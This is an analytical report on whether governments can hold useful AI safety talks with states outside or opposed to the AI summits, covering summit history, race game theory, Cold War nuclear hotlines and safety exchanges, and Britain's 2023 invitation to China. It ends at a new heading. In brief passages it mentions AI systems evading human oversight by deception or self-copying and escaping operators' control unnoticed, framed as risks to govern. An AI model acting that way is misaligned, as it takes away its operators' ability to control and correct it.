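# International dialogue on AI safety with states outside or opposed to the summits

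## The AI summits, the states outside them, and when talking can help

Since November 2023, governments have met in a series of summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Britain started the series to address the dangers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the first summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union accepted that such models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but also mentioned problems of control. The worst of these is usually called *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The signatories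 reasoned that because such risks cross borders, countries would do best to address them together.

Some countries have not attended the AI summits, and some that did refused to sign. Here, an *outside state* is one that a forum's hosts did not invite or admitted only to part of it, or one that attended and opposed the text. China is the main example. Russia is another, as is the United States when it has refused to sign. Can governments hold useful talks on AI safety with such states?

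People who think talking can help mostly have *limited engagement* in mind, meaning talks that keep to a few named risks and exclude sensitive subjects and technology. They hope to find common ground on dangers that threaten both sides and to gain some influence over what the other side does. Such talks are difficult because the parties distrust each other and are quarrelling over computer chips, either side may learn things the other would rather keep to itself, and nobody can check most of the promises.

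### The summits from 2023 to 2026

| Summit and host | Date | Absent, wholly or in part | Attended but did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park (United Kingdom) | 1–2 November 2023 | Russia; China on the second day | New Zealand, which joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul (South Korea, with the United Kingdom) | 21–22 May 2024 | Russia; China from the leaders' session | China |
| Paris (France, with India) | 10–11 February 2025 | Russia did not sign; its attendance is unclear | United States, United Kingdom |
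| New Delhi (India) | 16–20 February 2026 | None of the United States, United Kingdom, China or Russia | None of these four |

Britain invited China to the first summit despite protests from the former prime minister Liz Truss and others, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recorded that week. Reuters reported that the second day of talks did not include China's representatives. That day, a smaller group agreed to work together on testing new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the European Union and a set of American and European AI companies. Six months later, the same ten countries and the European Union, again without China, were the only signatories to the leaders' text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

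RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the tight safety focus and limited participation of the first two summits with the Paris summit, which the French hosts modelled on the big annual climate conferences. The New Delhi text drew even wider support, and ThePrint (2026) counted the United States, China, Britain and Russia among its endorsers. It is the only summit text that all four have backed. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, which may help explain why all four backed it.

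According to a note above the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the Paris statement covers only civilian uses of AI, following the approach of the two earlier summits. Talks about weapons have taken place at other meetings, with different participants.

### Four ways of being outside

Russia is the clearest example of an *uninvited* state. The organisers of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, DW reported. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Ukraine but not Russia. However, Rishi Sunak's spokesman would not discuss invitations when reporters asked, according to The Independent, so there is no record of a British decision to exclude Russia.

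China was *partly admitted* to the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the Korean meeting used the same invitation list as Bletchley and included China only in the ministers' session. Even this was more than China could expect elsewhere. Before the first summit, Garfinkel and Heim noted in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the OECD and the G7, whose members are mainly rich democracies, would probably leave China out by default. Partial admission also affects the texts. The leaders in Seoul, meeting without China, undertook "to protect and promote democratic values"; the Bletchley declaration, which China joined, has no such phrase. When a rival is absent, the other states can write a text closer to their own views, but the rival has made no commitment to follow it.

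A state can also be *present but not signing*. China took part in the Seoul talks and did not sign the ministers' statement, as The Independent reported. That statement was more specific than the Bletchley one. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and they gave examples: a model that helps non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself without permission. In Paris the positions were reversed. The United States and Britain stayed off the text, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported, and China is in the list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. A refusal of this sort does tell the others something, since they can see which text a government would accept and which it would not. They get nothing comparable from an absent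 state. (A missing signature can also mean very little. New Zealand was on the attendee list for Bletchley, did not appear in the declaration, and joined it almost a year later.)

Finally, a state can be *running a rival forum*, or trying to. In 2025, China proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation. A government with its own forum depends less on invitations from others and can invite them itself.

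Governments take these positions at particular meetings and change them quickly. China held three of the four in under two years and signed in Paris during that period. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the New Delhi text.

### Official and unofficial talks, and the chip controls

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In *official* talks (Track 1), representatives speak for their governments and can commit them. In *semi-official* talks (Track 1.5), officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. *Unofficial* talks (Track 2) include no serving officials, only people such as scientists, retired diplomats and company staff.

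The kinds of dialogue further down this list allow more frankness but carry less authority. An official speaks to a brief and may need clearance before admitting that her country's laboratories cannot reliably control some system, while a scientist can simply say so. But a scientist's agreement binds no government, and the conversation is unlikely to affect policy unless somebody reports it to people with power. Unofficial dialogue therefore tends to be most useful for working out what governments might later agree on, and for maintaining some contact when governments are not speaking to each other.

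*Export controls*, which are legal limits on selling certain goods or services to named countries, are part of the background to any talks between Washington and Beijing. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it applied the rule to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. It did so to slow China's progress in AI, since training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls, including by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

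Garfinkel and Heim thought that controls would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. If they are right, the controls can't replace talks, because China's safety practices will eventually matter to everyone. But the controls also make talks harder to hold. Beijing can refuse to discuss safety until Washington loosens the chip controls, a tactic diplomats call *linkage*. American officials responsible for keeping useful technology from China will also ask whether safety knowledge counts as useful technology. It sometimes does, because a detailed account of how a model failed a weapons test also shows what the model can do.

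### When talk can change what rivals do

A simple example with invented numbers helps show how talking could make a difference between states that distrust each other. In it, two states are developing AI, and each chooses either caution or racing. The table shows what a state gets from each choice, depending on what the other does.

| | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
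| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both are cautious. If only one races, it gets ahead, but with a rushed system that it may not control, so its payoff is 3. The cautious state falls behind and gets 0.

Let *p* be the probability, in one state's estimate, that the other will be cautious. Caution is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Caution is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

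4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which comes to *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that puts the chance at one half will race, because it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from caution, and it will do this even though it would much prefer that both held back. Now suppose something raises its estimate to three quarters. Caution is worth 3 and racing 2.75, and it holds back. Its aims are the same as before and so are the payoffs. It has only learned something about the other side, and in a situation like this, talks that convey real information can change what states do.

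The result changes if the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first state to build a very powerful system would dominate the rest. If the other state is cautious, a state now gets 5 by racing and 4 by being cautious. If the other races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is better whatever the other does, so no estimate of *p*, not even certainty, makes caution the better choice. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being cautious. Talk alone cannot help here, because neither state's choice depended on a mistake about the other.

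Game theorists call the first situation a *stag hunt* or *trust dilemma* and the second a *prisoner's dilemma*. They usually distinguish the two by their Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone. A stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both sides are cautious and a worse one where both race, while a prisoner's dilemma has only the one where both race.

Even in the first game, diplomacy is harder than it looks, for a reason the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A state that has already decided to race gets 3 if the other is cautious and 2 if the other races, so it wants the other to be cautious and will promise caution itself to encourage that. A state that honestly means to be cautious makes the same promise, so the listener learns nothing from it. The literature calls such messages, which the sender gives up nothing to send and nobody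 can check, *cheap talk*.

Promises can still help in the first game. If the other side believes the promise and holds back, the state that made it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. Exchanging promises may therefore give two states that almost trust each other enough confidence to hold back. But a promise can't do much where trust is missing, as it is with outside states almost by definition.

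A state has to back its words with a sacrifice or with something others can check. In the first game, a state set on racing gains 1 if the other wrongly believes its promise not to race (3 instead of 2). An honest state gains 2 from being believed (4 instead of the 2 it gets when both race). A gesture that sacrifices between 1 and 2 is therefore worth making only for an honest state, so the other state can believe the promise behind it. But suppose the other state might be one for which racing alone is worth 5. Such a state gains 3 from a successful lie, so any sacrifice large enough to deter it would also deter an honest state. The states then need an act that takes more from a racer than from an honest state. Inspection is the obvious candidate, since a state with nothing to hide in a data centre loses little by opening it to visitors.

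### Which game the AI race resembles

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to the racers themselves that each would rather cooperate as long as the other does. If the race were instead a prisoner's dilemma, treaties would not solve it on their view, because no realistic commitment could change the payoffs for states that believe their survival is at stake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is also hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues come close to this position, observing that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of such a system.

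On the other side, Abraham, Kavner and Moon named the second game in the title of their 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay also fits that game. He urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because he thought a healthy lead would leave time to get safety right, which amounts to saying that the lone racer does best. President Trump has made the same point: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will act as if the table's payoff for racing alone is 5, even if analysts would put a different number there.

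*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) left the matter open. It was about companies, but two of its points also apply to states. Any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma, the harder game, also solves a stag hunt, so it is safe to pursue in either. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

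*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that shows how much depends on the size of the danger. The unsafe choice earns a player more in every round, and two players who always make it earn 2 each per round, against 1 each for two who always play safe. But the unsafe pair also risks losing everything at the end of the race. Over the whole race, the safe pair can expect 59 points each, and the unsafe pair 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding the disaster. These are equal when the risk is 9 in 68, or about 13 per cent. Above that, both players can expect to do worse if they both always play unsafe than if they both always play safe, although the unsafe choice still earns more in each round.

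The same reasoning applies to the two-state example. If the lone racer's 5 comes with a one-in-five chance of a loss of control that leaves it with nothing, it is worth only 4 on average, no more than mutual caution. With any higher risk, the second game turns back into the first. So the claim that talk is useless in the second game holds for talk about intentions, but evidence about the danger might help if it convinces both governments and each can see that the other is convinced. Such evidence may still not change much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

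Intentions matter again if the first game is the right one. Rendall and colleagues claim that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's statements or behaviour to suggest that it is racing. If they are right, Americans may have set *p* too low, and information could correct them. Rendall and colleagues rightly qualify their claim with "at any rate in public", since a state racing in secret would want its public record to look much the same. They also warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe that the Americans are.

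Their practical proposal is to share safety research, which they think would signal cooperative intent. By Aumann's standard the signal seems weak, because a racing state also wants its rival's systems under control and so might share too. But sharing can help even without the signal, since the recipient can test the method on its own models without trusting the sender's account of anything else. This is an advantage over a promise to slow down. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is doubtful whether anyone could verify compliance with such a promise or whether states would tolerate the monitoring.

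### Three tests of usefulness

Signatures and warm statements are poor evidence that talks were useful, because a government that plans to change nothing can give both. Three other questions are better for judging whether talks were useful.

Talks convey information if a government learns something about the other side's systems, fears or plans and has some reason to believe it. This could be a technical finding that the government can test for itself, or an admission that was awkward for the other side to make. A repeated public position does not count.

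To tell whether talks changed a government's conduct, one has to find an act, such as a new safety rule, a notification sent, or a weapon or model held back, and then ask whether the government would have done the same without the talks. The second step is usually harder, because states often promise what they had already decided to do. Such a promise may still be worth having, since it makes a later reversal more embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of influence.

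One test of a channel between rivals is whether it has survived a serious dispute. Rivals need a channel most during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan or new chip controls, but that is also when one of them is most tempted to close it as punishment. Staying open through even one serious dispute is evidence of durability that no founding document can provide. If a channel has not yet faced a dispute, it is unknown whether it would survive one.

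## Nuclear safety exchanges and crisis lines between rivals

Advocates of AI talks between rivals often cite the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet they set up a direct line between their leaders, agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and discussed locks that would stop a rogue officer from using a weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) both draw on this history.

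The direct line and the warnings were *confidence-building measures*, modest steps meant to help rivals avoid misreading each other without limiting their forces or technology. Historians can now judge what these steps achieved, but nobody can yet judge similar steps for AI. American efforts to build something similar with China went much worse, and a fair comparison with AI has to include them.

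### The hotline

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed to American officials that Washington and Moscow set up a direct link. The idea made little progress until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement to establish the link on 20 June 1963 in Geneva. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider agreements would follow.

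The Moscow-Washington hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the planners feared a telephone would invite hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations, while writing would give leaders time to think. FAS's text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) makes each government responsible for equipment on its own soil and for delivering messages promptly to its leader, but does not oblige anyone to reply.

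The line was first put to serious use in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Simon and Simon count 19 messages between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and one relayed telegram from the American secretary of state. Their total of 20 matches the one in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Neither side had used the line during the three weeks in which the crisis built up, when it might have done the most good.

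Once fighting began, the messages did convey information. The Soviet press had accused American aircraft of taking part in the attack on Egypt. Johnson objected over the hotline on 6 June and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose reports confirmed Johnson's account, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. Moscow could check Johnson's claim, so it did not have to trust him. Kosygin never told him the result, and American diplomats went on rebutting the charge for days. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the attack, and Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt.

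Two days later Kosygin used the same line to send an ultimatum. If Israel did not stop, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, Johnson made no counter-threat, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the calm of the American reply. They also saw a danger in the hotline's speed. A KGB officer had instructions to find out over lunch how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place after the exchange was over. If the exchange had gone badly, the leaders would have acted without the information that slower channels could have provided.

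Johnson later told Kosygin that the correspondence had helped, and both men spoke of it warmly. Simon and Simon, however, conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. They know of ten other episodes in which either side used it during the Cold War. In one, Jimmy Carter objected to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, according to *Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?*, which found no evidence that the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. The hotline did prove durable, staying open through wars in which the two powers backed opposite sides. But it required little of either government, which probably made it easier to keep.

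### Warnings of accidents and rules at sea

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed one agreement to modernise the hotline and another that required them to use it. The second, the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. It must give advance notice of any missile test that will extend beyond its own territory towards the other side.

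A government that had fired a missile on purpose would also call it an accident, so a warning alone is weak evidence that the launch was accidental. The agreement also requires the side whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it, which is harder to fake. Notices of missile tests are easy to check, because the other side can use radar to see whether the missile flew where its owner had promised.

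The clearest case of a prompt warning came in October 1986, when fire broke out on K-219, a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic. Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Earlier that year, Moscow had said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days. The 1971 agreement might explain some of the difference, since it covered weapons but not civilian reactors. But Reagan and Gorbachev were about to meet at Reykjavik, and Moscow had recently been criticized for its silence over Chernobyl, so the warning is weak evidence of the agreement's own effect.

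At sea, the problem was behaviour that both navies could see. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed and crowded each other, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas. It required ships to:

- follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and stay well clear when operating near the other side's ships;
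- keep far enough away, when watching the other side, not to embarrass or endanger it;
- refrain from simulated attacks, such as aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships;
- use agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and warn mariners and pilots in advance of dangerous exercises.

The text sets no minimum distance between ships, because the negotiators could not agree on one, and it does not regulate submerged submarines. The agreement's main strength was the follow-up. Naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from both navies met privately every year to discuss them as matters of seamanship. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts between the two countries stopped.

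American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters in later years. The general easing of relations in the 1970s may explain some of the decline. The rules also had gaps that a determined government could use. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed as territorial waters rather than high seas.

### What the Americans told Moscow about locks

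A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters a code. The weapon's crew does not get the code until higher authority sends it. The Kennedy administration ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied soldiers had ready access to some of them.

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so Washington had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons as well. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American approach in a public speech that Soviet officials could read. Bucknall and colleagues say the Americans shared the basic designs. They say this was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

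The United States withheld the detailed engineering, including how a lock connected to the warhead. Anyone who knew that might be able to bypass the lock on a stolen American weapon or learn something about the warhead's design. The principle was enough for Soviet engineers to build their own version. They later fitted locks, but the Soviet leadership already insisted on tight central control of warheads and might well have had locks fitted without American advice.

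In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why such help sometimes reaches a rival and sometimes does not, comparing American decisions about the Soviet Union in the 1960s with later ones about Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple safety device by passing on the general idea and leaving the rival to do the rest. More advanced devices are harder to share because they are closely tied to the weapon's design, and making them work takes know-how that engineers pick up by working alongside each other. Sharing these devices is possible only where experts on both sides have dealt with each other long enough to judge what is safe to discuss. American and Russian weapons scientists had such a relationship in the 1990s, and they cooperated on nuclear security much more deeply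 than American and Chinese scientists ever did.

RAND draws the same lesson for AI, that contact between experts now may decide whether governments can cooperate later. But with only a few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of expert contact from that of political will, since governments that want to cooperate also let their scientists travel. China is an awkward case because its weapons scientists spent years building contacts with the Americans and asked them directly for the locks.

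### The weapons laboratories of America and China

The best account of those contacts is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker took part in them and directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, from 1986 to 1997. The paper describes how Harold Agnew, by then a former director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and took home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal short-sighted. The stated reason was also doubtful, because the treaty's ban on helping others make or acquire nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

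The visits continued nonetheless. In 1990 a group of Los Alamos staff and an intelligence official toured the test site and several laboratories, although the Chinese knew that most of the visitors worked in intelligence analysis. In October 1994 Hecker led another group to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the academy that designs China's warheads. He and his colleagues learned more about the programme than the United States had previously known. For example, they came to believe that Chinese weapons lacked *one-point safety*, a design standard under which an accident that sets off the conventional explosive at a single point will not cause a significant nuclear blast.

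The openness had limits. During Hecker's week in Mianyang, China carried out a nuclear test, and his hosts did not mention it to him.

Hecker wanted the laboratories to begin with open science, build trust and then move to weapon safety, as he was doing in Russia. But the State Department confined the first exchanges to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised them, mostly because they feared espionage. People now propose almost exactly this form of limited engagement for AI. The programme held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 it showed Chinese officials in Beijing how cameras, sensors, accounting systems and other tools could together protect nuclear material from theft.

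That year, a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating the leak of American rocket technology to China, and it soon began investigating the weapons laboratories as well. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had design information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, then one of the most advanced. The Cox committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen this information and could use it in its next missiles. Newspapers treated Los Alamos as the likely source. The laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors held him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

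A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It confirmed that China had obtained classified information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up Chinese weapons work. But it judged that the Chinese had more likely used the material to inform their own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before ending them. The exchanges stopped, though nobody showed that the information had leaked through them. American agencies discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories.

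An attempt to restart the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. In January 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge, asked for a letter saying that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons programme, could get officials to agree to "legal" but never to "mutually beneficial", because after the Cox report they did not believe it. The Chinese public had read that their country's weapons scientists owed their bombs to theft, and Hu said that the accusations had hurt both him and Qian personally.

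The less sensitive contacts lasted longer. American laboratories worked with China's civilian atomic energy institute, and in the run-up to the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that this work made Chinese nuclear material safer and that the weapons academy learned some of the methods from its civilian colleagues, though he admits that the Americans can't be sure how much it learned. By the summer of 2026 little official contact on nuclear security remained. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, attributed this to rivalry between the two countries. Experts still met unofficially, including that July at the training centre.

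Hecker thinks the exchanges were right and the Cox report a damaging mistake. He had a large part in the programme and might be expected to defend it, but some of his evidence supports his critics. He writes that the Chinese came less for particular secrets than to learn how the Americans organised research, trained people and tested their computer codes. China's weapons academy rebuilt itself on similar lines and is now, in his view, competitive in most of the technology for maintaining warheads without tests. Classification rules do not protect knowledge of how to organise research and train people, because it is not secret. China got much of that knowledge from universities and returning scientists, which suggests that the laboratory visits made only a modest difference. It was still reasonable for officials to fear that the visits would strengthen a rival.

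### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew China's military leaders, tried for hours to reach someone in authority and got no answer. The two presidents had agreed in 1998 to have a hotline between them, but it did not resolve the standoff. China released the crew after 11 days, once Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

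In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Washington said it was a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. The Pentagon said it asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart immediately after the shootdown, and that Beijing declined. China's defence ministry answered that the American action had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

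The two refusals have different explanations. In 2001 Chinese officials probably did not yet know what had happened, and few of them would speak to a foreigner before the leadership had decided on a position. In 2023 Beijing refused openly, as a protest, though the American secretary of state still met China's senior diplomat in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines benefit the United States more than China, because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to the Chinese coast. On that view, leaving calls unanswered helps deter those operations.

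The Soviet Union and the United States wanted their hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, and in 1967 the Soviet side wrote first. No comparable scare prompted the lines to Beijing. The equipment was good enough in both cases, so a better line would not have helped.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of what nuclear agreements between rivals achieved depended on governments owning the weapons. Moscow could promise to report a stray missile or keep its destroyers at a distance because it commanded those forces. But companies build frontier AI, so a government may learn late, or never, that one of their systems has done something dangerous. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 can carry only what each government knows, so its value will partly depend on laws or contracts that require companies to report incidents to their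 own governments.

Nuclear weapons are also fairly easy to count and watch. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port, radar detects launches, and seismic stations pick up all but very small tests. AI models are harder to track because they are files that can be copied. An AI system that escapes its operators' control may leave no sign abroad until it causes damage, and that damage may look like an ordinary cyberattack. A government could falsely claim an accident as easily as in 1971, and the other side would have less evidence to check the claim against.

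Nuclear and AI safety technologies also differ. A permissive action link does not make a bomb more powerful, although it may make a government more willing to deploy the bomb widely. In AI, methods that make a model safer often make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improves both its behavior and its performance. A government could share the principle of the lock without sharing the engineering, but it is unclear how many AI safety methods can be separated in this way.

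RAND therefore suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters and discuss how to manage risk or report incidents. The 1971 and 1972 agreements were similar in that neither required anyone to explain how a weapon worked. Avoiding technical matters would not remove the danger of a political backlash. American officials had limited the laboratory exchanges to subjects they considered safe, but an espionage scandal about other matters still ended them within a few years.

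## Britain's invitation to China for the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

Britain had a spying scandal in 2023 while it was deciding whether to invite China to a summit on AI safety, and it sent the invitation anyway. An earlier espionage scandal had helped end the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. The dispute that followed Britain's invitation raised most of the general arguments for and against dealing with an outside state on AI.

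### From "like-minded" guests to an invitation

Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit in June 2023 and at first suggested that it would invite only "like-minded" governments. It later backed away from this position, according to Air Street Press, the publication of an investment firm that opposed inviting China. By early autumn, the press was reporting that China would attend "in some capacity", perhaps on the sidelines, although the European Union, the United States and Japan had all objected.

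In September 2023 The Sunday Times revealed that police had arrested a researcher in the British Parliament that March on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. The news gave opponents of the invitation their best evidence at the time that China was a threat. Later that month the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. Prosecutors charged the researcher and another man in 2024 but dropped the case in 2025, before any trial.

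On the eve of the summit, the American ambassador in London distanced Washington from the invitation, saying "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," NDTV reported. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips, and the day after that Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that called for cooperation and opposed technological barriers. Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, seems to have had the same worry. In LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, he said he expected the Chinese to come but would have to "wait and see who actually turns up".

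Liz Truss wrote to Sunak a week before the summit, asking him to withdraw China's invitation and work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak answered in a speech that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He did not yet know whether China would sign anything.

### Which sessions China attended

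China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended the first day of the summit, 1 November. On the second day he appeared at no public events and was missing from the group photograph, so reporters concluded that Britain had excluded China that day. China's science ministry then said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

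The official papers make it possible to reconcile these accounts. The UK government's programme had two parallel sets of talks on 2 November. Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened her counterparts from other countries. The statement from Sunak's meeting lists every government that took part, and China is not among them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three other roundtables that day, which Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly chaired, but does not list the states that took part.

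Wu therefore missed the leaders' session but probably sat in at least one of the ministers' meetings. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is consistent with this. It states that "a number of countries" agreed on 2 November to the testing of new models before release, while all the countries present supported a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The digital ministers committed to work on that report together.

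Britain never explained the arrangement. It described the people in Sunak's session as "like-minded", the word it had first used for the whole summit. Dowden had said the day before that China might not belong in some sessions. Reuters also mentioned protocol, since Wu was junior to the others in the leaders' session, including the American vice-president.

### What Wu asked for and what China signed

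Wu spoke at the opening session, sharing the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Gale and Xing (2023) reported in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that he offered to communicate more on AI safety and called for an "open, fair, and effective" international framework. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have a greater say. Yuan noted that the delegation promoted Xi's new initiative as well.

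Wu aimed two of his points at the Americans. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Wu defended the open release of AI models, from which Chinese developers benefit, and said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. The second point referred to the chip controls.

The Bletchley Declaration, in the UK government's text, contains nothing on chips or open release. It does promise to help developing countries build up their AI capacity, though Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria also signed and had their own reasons to want that. On frontier AI, the signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. They set themselves two tasks:

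- "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and building a scientific understanding of them;
- "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", which includes testing tools and more openness from the companies developing frontier AI.

The word "respective" means that each country writes its own policy, and the declaration adds that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. It sets no deadline, creates no institution and provides no way to check whether countries comply. Still, China signed the statement that these models could do catastrophic harm, including by accident, so it can't easily claim now that Western governments invented the problem to hold China back.

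### Arguments for inviting China

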